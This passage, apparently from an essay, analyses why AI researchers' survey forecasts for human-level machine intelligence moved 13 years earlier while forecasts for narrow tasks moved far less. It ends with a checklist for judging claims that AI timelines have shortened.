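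Much of the difference, though, arises because researchers expected most of the specific tasks within ten years, so those dates couldn't move 13 years earlier without landing in the past. Measured from 2023, the HLMI date moved from 37 years away to 24, a cut of 35%. Moving one year earlier is a cut of 33% for a task three years away and 14% for a task seven years away. In proportion to the wait, the task dates moved less than the HLMI date, but not close to 13 times less.

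The same change in probability also moves the 50% date further when an event is distant. In 2022 researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, so the probability rose by only 1.3 percentage points a year on average. A straight line between those dates gives about a 33% chance by 2047. A year later, researchers gave it a 50% chance by 2047. That increase of 17 points is substantial, but it sounds less dramatic than moving the 50% date 13 years earlier. For a task expected in seven years, the probability has to rise by about seven points a year to reach 50%, so an increase of seven points would move its date by only about a year.

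Some of the remaining difference may reflect a reasonable change of mind about what the narrow tasks show. A researcher could have expected AI to write good essays by about 2024 and still have thought that this would be little evidence of general ability. After seeing one system write essays, translate and program, they might have concluded that the remaining steps would take less time than they had thought. Their forecast for HLMI would then move earlier, while their forecasts for the tasks stayed the same.

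Epoch AI points out that someone can have a late date for HLMI because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they doubt that benchmarks are good evidence about HLMI. In the survey for 2025, people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But the AI Futures Project found that people with HLMI dates up to 2030 and people with later dates were about equally accurate over the year, so a year of benchmark results evidently did little to show which group was right about HLMI.

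The FAOL forecasts provide some evidence against drift in the meaning of HLMI. Measured from 2023, the predicted time until FAOL fell from 141 years to 93. That is a 34% cut, almost the same as the 35% cut for HLMI. If the HLMI forecast had changed only because researchers started to picture a chatbot when they read "every task", there would be no obvious reason for the forecast for "every occupation" to change by the same proportion. The match is partly luck, since the FAOL dates lie far beyond most of the years that respondents were asked to consider. ChatGPT could also have changed how people read both definitions.

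Most of the difference between one year and 13 is probably due to distance, and much of the rest to a new view of how narrow skills relate to general ability. Unstated changes in definition may also have contributed, but the survey results can be explained without them.

### A checklist for claims that timelines have shortened

1. **Read both questions in full.** If they differ, look for a third date that allows the change to be split, and give the result for both orders.
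2. **Compare the same statistic.** A 10% year, a most likely year and a median can move in different directions, and so can dates from different methods of combining answers.
3. **Find out who answered.** The same people are best. Otherwise, estimate how far a change in the group could have moved the date.
4. **Check the conditions**, such as "if nobody slows AI down" or "if AGI arrives before 2100".
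5. **Allow for the time that has passed.** A date that stays the same for years while nothing arrives may mean that forecasters have become more optimistic.
6. **Look at more than two readings.** One forecaster's date can lengthen and shorten by three years within 20 months.
7. **Look for a concrete question that moved too.** If only the vaguest one did, its readers may have changed what they take it to mean.
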